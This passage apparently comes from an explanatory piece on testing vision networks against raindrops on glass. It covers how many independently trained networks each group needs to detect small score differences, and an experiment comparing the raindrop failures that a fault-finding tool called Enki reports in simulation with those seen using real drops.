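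Each group needs several independently trained networks. If scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of one point, an experiment needs about 17 networks per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, or six for a two-point difference. Most of the gains in real rain described above are smaller than two points, so an experiment with only two or three networks per group would probably miss them.

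The same wet glass could test how well Enki finds faults. Researchers could take 50 drops from Enki's archive, 50 selected from random ones and 50 picked at random, and place real drops of the same size and position on the glass. They would count how many of the simulated failures also occurred in the photographs, and how many different kinds of mistake each group exposed. Because the drops would be real, the raindrop formula could not have caused any fault that appeared.
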